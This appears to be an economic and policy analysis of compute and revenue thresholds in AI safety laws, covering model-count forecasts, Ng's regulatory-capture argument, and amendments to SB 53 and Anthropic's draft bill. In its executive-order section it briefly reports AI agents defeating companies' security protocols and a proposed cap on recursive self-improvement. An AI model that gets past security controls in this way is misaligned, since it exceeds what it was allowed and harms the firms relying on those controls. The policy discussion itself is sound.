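Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of models above each threshold to the end of 2028. They first projected the world's total computing power for AI, assuming it grows about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of one source's estimate of 3.4-fold and the 6.3-fold that past training data suggested, with three times as much weight on the first. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

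They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as developers had from 2017 to 2023. In those years, a group of models ten times larger than those in another group received roughly ten times as much compute. They mostly drew the largest single run's share from between 5% and 50%. They ran the simulation 1,000 times and reported the median and the range that held 90% of the results.

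| End of year | Models above 10²⁵ | Models above 10²⁶ | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two columns of counts are running totals, while the last covers a single year's releases, so comparing 165 with 15 exaggerates the difference. Subtracting each year's median from the next year's gives yearly counts that can be compared more fairly. The number of new models above 10²⁶ rises from 7 in 2025 to 34 in 2028, while the number of new models near the largest run stays at about 15 a year.

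Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, the same years that supplied the data they had fitted it to. Every actual count fell inside the 90% range. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but the overlap in years weakens it. They also warn that their source, Epoch's database of notable models, leaves out many smaller ones, so the medians are probably too low for thresholds far below the frontier. On the other hand, the totals include models available only to Chinese users, which neither US nor EU rules would cover.

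Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached similar numbers with a different method, which starts from investment in the largest training run. It projected around 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Both forecasts use the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be.

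These forecasts are hard to check against what has happened since. In mid-2025, Epoch listed 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might belong there, which fits the forecast of 32 to 64 for the end of that year. But CSIS found only about eighteen on Epoch's list in May 2026. A model's training compute doesn't fall after it is trained, so Epoch must have changed what it records. For example, its 2025 list gave a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but its later table of capability scores leaves the compute field blank.

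CSIS found three models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, while the forecast range for the end of 2026 starts at 12. The difference is probably due to models whose compute nobody outside the developers has estimated. Between February and June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released at least thirteen models that outscore GPT-5, and Epoch's table has no compute figure for any of them. Some are variants that share a training run, but if nine came from separate runs above 10²⁶, the total would already be 12. The forecast could easily be right, but public data can't confirm it.

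A count of models also overstates the number of firms. The 33 models on the 2025 list came from twelve companies, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. At the same ratio, the 81 models above 10²⁶ that Kumar and Manning project for 2028 would come from about 30 companies (range 16 to 54). That estimate is probably too high, because established developers keep adding models.

Thirty companies is still far more than the handful the state laws cover today. The 2025 list also shows which firms are next to cross a threshold after the leading developers have passed it. They include Mistral and Inflection, two start-ups with models at or just above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the oil company Aramco.

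### Andrew Ng's argument

Andrew Ng, who founded Google Brain, made the best-known argument that a compute threshold will reach small companies. The blogger ajitjaokar quotes it in *Regulatory Capture*. "Today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch," Ng writes, so as AI progresses, companies without the compliance staff of big technology firms will run into the threshold. He adds that reporting duties tend to grow heavier over time, as the tax code has. He would regulate applications, such as underwriting software and self-driving cars, and leave the training of general models alone.

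Ng was also among the opponents of SB 1047, according to Fortune (2024). Opponents said the bill could concentrate power in a few rich companies. In an interview about the bill, a16z claimed that an Apple Macintosh G4 from the 1990s would have counted as a national security threat by its standards, confusing a computer's speed with the total number of operations in a training run. A computer that performs a billion operations a second would need about three billion years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

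In October 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, applied Ng's argument to a draft bill from Anthropic with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the post in which he wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley." EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that the warning rests on a comparison with leading models, which now take around 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the threshold.

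How soon Ng's prediction comes true depends on a firm's budget and the threshold. The next table starts from today's $7 million and $70 million and assumes computing keeps getting cheaper at Epoch's rate.

| Budget for one run today | Reaches 10²⁵ on a constant budget | Reaches 10²⁶ on a constant budget | Reaches 10²⁶ if the budget doubles every year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 million | Already there | 10 months | 4 months |
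| $20 million | Already there | 3 years | 14 months |
| $5 million | 10 months | 6½ years | 2½ years |
| $1 million | 5 years | 11 years | 4 years |

Ng's claim is already nearly true under the EU's threshold, because a start-up that can spend $7 million on a training run can cross it, and the Act has no revenue test that would exempt such a firm. Under a threshold based on compute alone and set at 10²⁶, his claim would become true of well-funded start-ups within a year or two, and of firms with $1 million to spend in the late 2030s. Sacks's "most of Silicon Valley" is an overstatement under either threshold, since most software companies use or adapt models that someone else trained.

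The table also assumes that firms spend whatever they can on compute, but many have no reason to. A company that sells an assistant for lawyers may need only a certain level of ability. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for that ability threefold a year and chips get 1.49 times cheaper each year, its cost falls about 4.5-fold a year. An ability that costs $70 million today would cost $16 million in one year and $3.5 million in two. Because each year's training run would need only a third of the compute, the firm would move away from the threshold even if its product stayed the same.

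Ng's argument therefore holds for entrants that try to keep up with the leaders, because they have to use more training compute whether or not algorithms improve. These entrants are also the most likely to take customers from an incumbent, so the argument still matters to the question of moats, though it applies to fewer firms than Ng suggests.

### A threshold that follows the largest run

Transformer answers Ng by proposing that the threshold rise over time. Only a handful of the largest companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would then have to comply. Kumar and Manning describe how to automate this. At the start of each quarter, a regulator would look up the largest training run so far and cover any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute.

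The table below shows what such a rule would do over time. It assumes that the largest run is 10²⁷ today and grows fivefold a year, that the challenger's run triples each year, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year.

| | Today | In 1 year | In 2 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest run | 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁸ |
| Threshold at a tenth of the largest run | 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
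| Challenger's run | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 4.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Compute for an ability that takes 10²⁶ today | 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

The challenger would cross a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ in about eight months, but it would never reach the relative one unless it grew faster than the leader. This is why Kumar and Manning's forecast stays at about 15 new models a year under the relative threshold. The reply to Ng is correct about the number of covered firms.

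However, a relative threshold is harder to administer than a fixed one. A developer can calculate its own compute before training starts, but a relative threshold depends on a rival's largest training run, which the rival may keep secret. An outside estimate that is off by a factor of ten could wrongly cover or exempt every firm whose compute falls within that range. The regulator would need confidential reports from the leading developers and would have to publish the threshold early enough for other firms to plan.

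One exceptional run could also exempt every developer but the leader. If the leader went from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ while five rivals stayed at 5 × 10²⁶, the threshold would jump to 10²⁷ and all five rivals would become exempt, though their models would be as dangerous as before. A law could avoid this by ranking models, as Epoch does when it labels a model "frontier" if it was among the top ten by training compute at its release. A developer would then need to know the training compute of about ten rival models instead of one.

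Kumar and Manning point out that a relative threshold, which would exempt models far behind the leader, makes sense if risk depends on a model's position relative to the frontier, and less sense if it depends on the amount of compute itself. Some risks don't shrink when a competitor builds a larger model. A model that can help an amateur make a pathogen can still do so two years later. Algorithms also improve, and at a threefold yearly gain, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations two years from now would match one that takes 9 × 10²⁶ today. Small firms that cross a fixed threshold late will therefore have more capable models than the large firms had when they crossed it.

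### A fixed number with a second test

The state laws address Ng's objection with a revenue test, which can be applied without knowing the size of a rival's training run. As 10²⁶ operations get cheaper, more start-ups will cross the compute threshold, but each will have only the lighter duties until its revenue also passes $500 million. A start-up with a constant budget of $20 million for its training run would reach that lighter tier around the end of 2029.

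The revenue threshold limits growth in the number of covered firms but does not prevent it. At Epoch's rate of improvement, a training run of 10²⁶ operations will cost about $14 million in 2030, or 3% of the revenue of the smallest company the main duties can reach. By then the compute test will exclude few large companies that want to train their own model. Any of the roughly 9,100 large American companies that Out of Control counted could then become a covered developer, like the retailer in the earlier examples. This would add costs for some potential rivals of the AI incumbents, such as banks and retailers, but not for the small firms Ng had in mind, because start-ups would stay exempt from the main duties.

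SB 1047's second test was a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which only the legislature could change, according to a California Assembly analysis. If 10²⁶ operations cost $140 million, the cost test would have made no difference. At today's $70 million, it would exempt every model below about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, and by 2030 every model below about 7 × 10²⁶. Because $100 million buys more compute as chips improve, a dollar threshold answers the pocket-watch argument. It doesn't adjust for growing budgets, which cause most of the increase in compute, but Ng isn't worried about firms that spend $100 million on a single run.

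As algorithms improve, some models fall below the threshold, and none of these second tests catches them. Transformer says it is unclear whether thresholds should eventually rise, to cover only the frontier, or fall, because dangerous abilities will spread to smaller models. Based on the figures in the last table, after two years a threshold that followed the largest run would be at 2.5 × 10²⁷, and one that followed a given ability would be at 1.1 × 10²⁵, more than 200 times lower.

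## How lawmakers have moved thresholds down and up

Lawmakers can also change the thresholds themselves, and so far they have both raised and lowered them. An amendment that lowers a threshold could bring more firms under the obligations than several years of falling chip prices would, and it could take effect before a previously exempt start-up was ready to comply. Critics expect thresholds to fall, because a government that regulates a few companies may later want to regulate more.

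### Who can change each number

In California, only the legislature can change the thresholds. From January 1, 2027, the Department of Technology must advise it every year on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer," according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under SB 53, the department should aim for definitions that pick out models at the frontier and developers with ample resources, and should consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it. These instructions favor raising the compute threshold as the leading models grow, but the legislature can ignore the department's advice.

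The European Commission can change the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations through a delegated act, a regulation it writes under powers the AI Act gives it. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block the change within three months and can extend that period by another three. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust the threshold so that it keeps reflecting the state of the art. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because dangerous abilities then need less compute, while cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it, because small firms can then afford larger training runs.

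California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency set the bill's compute thresholds by regulation from 2027, but not its dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation. The California Legislature's digest of the bill says that a board had to approve the regulations before they took effect. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* gives the threshold for fine-tuning someone else's model as $10 million in computing and "currently" 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If the agency had cut the main compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ operations, a developer that spent $20 million on training would still have been exempt, because the bill also required more than $100 million in computing costs.

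The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise its thresholds by regulation, which leaves any reduction to Congress.

### Why it matters whether an agency or a legislature decides

An agency can usually change a threshold faster than a legislature, which has to find time for a bill, win a majority in each house and persuade the governor or president to sign it. The slower process protects exempt firms from a sudden reduction in the threshold, but it also delays increases. As training runs grow, a fixed compute threshold covers more firms every year, even if the legislature does nothing. An agency could prevent this by raising the threshold regularly.

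An agency that can also lower the threshold creates uncertainty. Suppose a developer has trained a frontier model, earns $200 million a year and does not expect to grow. A $500 million revenue threshold doesn't affect it unless someone lowers the threshold. As in the earlier example, preparing now costs $300,000. If the threshold fell a year later, having prepared would save the developer $1 million then. At a 10% discount rate, it should therefore start preparing once it thinks the chance of a reduction is above 33%. The developer probably wouldn't start just because the agency had a vague power to change the rules, but it might if the agency published a proposal, even one it later dropped.

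Large companies may also find it easier to influence an agency. They can send specialists to every technical consultation, while a ten-person start-up has nobody to spare. A vote in the legislature attracts more attention, and Stigler thought small firms had more influence in politics than in the market.

Few people understand frontier AI well enough to advise a government, and they change employers. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, which advises California on whom SB 53 should cover, lists contributors who have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports. Any agency that sets thresholds will depend partly on people with ties to the covered developers, though these moves don't show that anyone's advice was biased.

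SB 1047 divided responsibility for the thresholds between an agency and the legislature, which was a better answer to these problems than giving it all to either one. Engineers at an agency are well placed to judge how many operations make a model dangerous. How much a small firm can afford is a political question, and the bill left the dollar amounts to the legislature.

### How SB 53's revenue threshold rose

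SB 53 at first defined a "large developer" by compute alone. In July 2025, a California Assembly committee added a revenue test of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups." According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill at that stage also let the attorney general redefine the term by regulation to keep up with advances in technology.

By September the legislature had raised the revenue test to $500 million and replaced the attorney general's power with yearly advice from the Department of Technology. It also excluded all models below the compute threshold and let frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue produce a simpler transparency report.

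The committee said these changes addressed opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that the bill became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. Its sponsors seemed to have enough votes, since the state Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0. They had more reason to worry about the governor, who had vetoed SB 1047 the year before.

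The higher revenue threshold helped developers that were no longer small but still much smaller than the incumbents. A duty that costs $5 million a year takes 5% of a company's revenue at $100 million and 1% at $500 million. Removing the attorney general's power also helped these developers, because the main duties can now apply to them only if they grow or the legislature passes another bill.

Other lawmakers then moved in the same direction. New York replaced its compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, went further by adding a revenue test even for ordinary "frontier developers," who have lighter duties. The state laws have no such test for that group, so a start-up without sales would have had fewer duties under the draft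 than it does in California.

Investor lobbying explains part of this, but many lawmakers also want to spare start-ups. Appenzeller and Perault write that when Andreessen Horowitz complains about a proposal, policymakers often ask how they can "carve out Little Tech." "Little Tech" is the firm's name for small technology companies.

### Pressure to cover more companies

Soon after SB 53 passed, a law firm's article, Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), predicted that the threshold for laws like this one would fall as AI became more widely available and the industry expanded. It advises businesses below the threshold to build the law's obligations into their compliance programs anyway. Such advice can lead businesses to comply before they have to, even if the threshold never falls.

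The article compares SB 53 with the California Consumer Privacy Act, which inspired similar laws in other states. The privacy law is a good precedent for other states copying California, but it doesn't support the idea that thresholds will fall, because its own threshold rose. At first it covered businesses that handled the personal information of 50,000 people, households or devices a year. In 2020 California's voters approved raising this to 100,000 people or households.

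Pressure for stricter regulation grew in the summer of 2026, when an incident at OpenAI fell outside SB 53's reporting duty. In September Governor Newsom responded with an executive order, which LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that defeated companies' security protocols and people who apparently tried to use AI to make biological weapons. Both concerns are about what AI can do, regardless of how much its developer earns.

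The order led to a report by the state's Government Operations Agency, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the governor released on November 18. His announcement, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists four new elements:

- baseline standards for all AI developers
- mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment
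- a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor

A literal reading of "all AI developers" would end the small-firm exemption. It would cover the company in the earlier examples that has $20 million in revenue and fine-tunes an open model for law firms. If independent testing cost that company $300,000 per version and it released four versions a year, it would pay $1.2 million annually. That is 6% of its revenue, or 30% of its profit at a 20% margin. That cost would be a much stronger barrier to entry than anything in SB 53.

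The announcement also supports a narrower reading. It says that the state, "not companies themselves," should set the standards that all AI companies must follow. Under SB 53, each covered developer writes its own safety framework, so "all" may mean every developer that already has to write one. The announcement also refers to independent oversight of "powerful AI models," which probably wouldn't include a small legal assistant. It gives no compute, revenue or spending threshold for its recommendations, so it doesn't establish which firms they would cover.

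The narrower reading seems more likely, because California has thousands of companies that build some kind of AI model and could not quickly find enough qualified testers for all of them. The legislature would still have to turn the recommendations into a bill, and the next governor would decide whether to sign it, since Newsom leaves office in January 2027. But start-ups have reason to watch how that bill defines a developer, because a broad definition could undo what the $500 million test achieved.

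### Anthropic's proposal for a lower compute threshold

Anthropic, which the rules already cover, made the clearest proposal to lower a threshold. On June 10, 2026, it called on Congress to require independent safety tests and to let the government block dangerous models. Quartz (2026) reports that the proposal would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold. It would cover only developers with more than $500 million in revenue from AI or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. Violations would bring fines tied to global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

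Like Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test, these tests would cover the funded lab from the earlier comparison and exempt the retailer, since only AI revenue counts. The fine-tuner would be exempt even if its total included the compute used to train the original model. A start-up could spend $7 million on a training run that crosses 10²⁵ operations without taking on any duties.

Anthropic presented the size thresholds as proof that it was not trying to hold back smaller rivals. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August that the company tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). He pointed out that many of the rules Anthropic had supported exempted companies below a revenue or spending threshold.

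#### The leaked bill

On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The 37-page draft was last edited on September 29, has no sponsor and does not mention Anthropic (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). The company soon confirmed its role. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft translated the June ideas into legislative language and that the company had shared it with a small number of congressional offices (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

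Like the June proposal, the draft combines a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations with a revenue test of $500 million, but it has two tiers. Rijo reports that the first tier, "frontier developers", covers anyone doing business across state or national borders who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10²⁵ operations, counting later fine-tuning. This tier has no revenue test. The biggest AI labs would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days, and pay outside experts to check their models and grade them every 180 days.

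David Sacks warned that this bill would eventually reach most of Silicon Valley. In the same October post, which 24/7 Wall St. reproduced, he said some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to "true frontier companies." On November 30, after Amodei had publicly appealed for federal legislation, Sacks argued that companies with more money could absorb the costs more easily than small firms and independent developers, according to EconoTimes. He had said earlier that specialized models put pressure on the makers of closed models by offering lower prices and faster answers. A rule that raised the cost of specialized models would therefore protect the large laboratories from some of their competition.

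The revenue test resolves most of this objection. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would enter the first tier if it trained a model above 10²⁵, but it would not count as a large developer. Its costs would depend on the first tier's duties. Duties like California's lighter ones (a short report with each model and reports of rare incidents) might cost $100,000 a year, or 0.5% of revenue. If the first tier also required an outside evaluation every 180 days, at $300,000 each, the evaluations would add about $600,000 a year, or 3% of revenue. Sacks's warning would then be justified for small firms that train models of that size.

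A spending test like the one in the June proposal would bring well-funded laboratories with little revenue into the upper tier, and these are the entrants most likely to challenge Anthropic. But a company that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research can afford an evaluator.

#### What Anthropic's own models used

In December Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that a lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most companies.

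This matters for Sacks's argument, which compares 10²⁵ with the roughly 10²⁷ operations that he associates with leading models. If most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ operations, some of the world's strongest models are less than ten times above the proposed threshold, not a hundred times. A threshold of 10²⁶ would then miss many of them, and the safety case for a lower number is much stronger than Sacks allows. The statement also makes it less likely that Anthropic's unlisted models explain the gap between the number of models forecast to exceed 10²⁶ and the three that CSIS counted.

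The disclosure also makes the proposal look less like an attempt to build a moat. California covers a company once it has trained one model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the company must publish risk summaries only for models above that threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would extend this requirement to most of Anthropic's recent releases, but would add little work for a rival whose models are all above 10²⁶ already.

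But the burden on Anthropic would still be small. The company already publishes system cards, and it has billions of dollars in revenue to spread the cost over. A small firm that crossed the lower threshold might have to report on only one model and still pay a larger share of its revenue. McCandlish's claim is believable if it refers to the number of models affected, but it doesn't show which companies would find compliance hardest.

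#### Criticism from safety advocates

Safety advocates criticized the same draft for demanding too little. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The evaluators would register with the department but need no license. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) cites a warning from Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

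Cheap audits would have mixed effects on competition. They would reduce the fixed cost for a challenger that had just grown large enough to be covered. But customers would learn little about safety from an undemanding auditor's favorable report, so covered developers would gain less from having one.

Hashim also objects that the bill is rigid. It would override state laws such as SB 53, and it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could make the rules stricter, which would reassure small firms that fear heavier duties. But if nobody adjusted the threshold of 10²⁵, falling computing costs would still bring more start-ups into the first tier every year. Cimino said the wording on state laws did not match Anthropic's intentions, and the company has promised to rewrite it.

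### Thresholds that rose and fell in older laws

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 placed stricter rules on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply particular rules to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. Consumer prices had risen about 15% since 2010, so inflation alone would have justified a threshold of only around $58 billion. After years of complaints from mid-sized banks about the cost of the rules, Congress had decided that these banks were not risky enough to need all of them.

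The change reduced a disadvantage that mid-sized banks had faced against the largest ones. But Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's review concluded that its own lighter approach after the 2018 law had made supervision less effective. In July 2023 regulators proposed stricter capital rules for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. The banks fought the proposal, and the regulators did not adopt it in that form or restore the old threshold.

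In 2025, the European Commission twice proposed extending relief for small firms to larger ones. In February, it proposed requiring sustainability reports only from companies with more than 1,000 employees, up from 250. In November, it proposed giving "small mid-caps" some of the relief that the AI Act offers small and medium-sized companies, including simpler documentation and lower maximum fines. Small mid-caps have fewer than 750 employees and either up to €150 million in turnover or up to €129 million in assets.

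The AI proposal would not raise the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It would lower costs for some companies that cross the threshold by changing how they comply and how much they can be fined. A European start-up with 300 employees that trained a model above the threshold would still have the duties for models with systemic risk.

Other thresholds have fallen. California used to require family leave only from employers with at least 50 workers, but since 2021 the duty has applied to those with five or more, because legislators wanted more workers to have the same right. In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowered the threshold above which factories must report their use of lead to 100 pounds a year. It had been at least 10,000 pounds, but the EPA lowered it because lead stays in the environment and is harmful in small amounts.

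The lead rule is the more worrying precedent for small AI developers. If researchers found that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could help someone make a biological weapon, a regulator would have a similar reason to lower a compute threshold, and the developer's low revenue would be a weak argument against doing so. The bank rule is a closer precedent when lawmakers think smaller firms pose less risk and hear mainly about the costs.

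### Whether thresholds tend to fall

| Rule | Change | Effect on the number of firms covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, before it passed in 2025 | Revenue test of $100 million added, then raised to $500 million | Fewer |
| New York RAISE Act, 2026 | Compute-based test for large developers replaced by California's tests | Fewer |
| US bank rules, 2018 | $50 billion in assets raised to $250 billion | Fewer |
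| California privacy law, 2020 vote | 50,000 people, households or devices raised to 100,000 people or households | Fewer |
| US lead reporting, 2001 | At least 10,000 pounds a year cut to 100 | More |
| California family leave, 2021 | 50 employees cut to five | More |
| Anthropic's proposal, 2026 | Compute cut from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, with a revenue test of $500 million | More, if enacted |
| California's November report, 2026 | Baseline standards for "all AI developers" | Possibly many more, if enacted |

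The table is a selection of cases, so it can't show how often thresholds fall, but it does show that they don't always fall. Lawmakers have mostly raised thresholds when firms complained about costs and no recent disaster gave them a reason not to. They have lowered thresholds when new evidence of harm appeared or when they wanted to extend a right to more people.

The AI cases follow the same pattern over a much shorter time. In 2025 the industry's objections dominated, and the thresholds rose. After the incidents of summer 2026, the governor's report and Anthropic's bill both called for wider coverage. No legislature has yet lowered an AI threshold, but political conditions now favor increases less than they did.

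The kind of threshold also matters. Anthropic proposed a much lower compute threshold but kept California's revenue threshold of $500 million. The FRONTIER Act has a low revenue threshold but covers only developers that spend $1 billion on AI, which exempts almost every small firm. If compute thresholds keep falling while financial ones mostly stay put, the rules will cover more models from companies that are already large and leave start-ups with light duties or none. The main exception is the phrase "all AI developers" in California's announcement, which deserves more attention from anyone worried about moats than the dispute over 10²⁵ does.

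### What can hold a threshold in place

A fixed revenue floor protects small firms best, because companies below it are exempt from the main duties however the compute threshold changes. SB 1047 did something similar with spending on computing. With a floor, an agency can lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve without covering companies that can't afford to comply. But a small company with a dangerous model is also exempt, so a law could require incident reporting regardless of revenue, as California does.

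In 1976 Congress required companies to notify the government before mergers worth more than $15 million, and it left that threshold unchanged until 2000. Prices had tripled by then, so the law covered many deals that would have been too small to report in 1976. Congress raised the threshold to $50 million and indexed it, so that it adjusts automatically with the size of the economy. By 2025 it had reached $126.4 million.

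Indexing the AI laws' revenue threshold to inflation would make little difference for years. SB 53 does not index its $500 million threshold. At 3% inflation a year, that amount would be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years, which would still exempt nearly all start-ups. A compute threshold needs adjustment far more urgently, but it would have to follow the size of the largest training runs rather than consumer prices, which would be difficult where data on those runs is secret.

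An expiry date forces lawmakers to reconsider a rule, but its effect on small firms depends on what expires. If the legislature does nothing, all firms are freed when the duties expire, whereas small firms become subject to the law when their exemption expires. The SEC repeatedly delayed the Sarbanes-Oxley audit requirement for small companies, which worked like an exemption with an expiry date. More of these companies bought the audit while they thought the exemption might end than after Congress had made it permanent. Lawmakers who want to keep a threshold stable should put an expiry date on the duties or on an agency's power to change the number, but not on the small-firm exemption.
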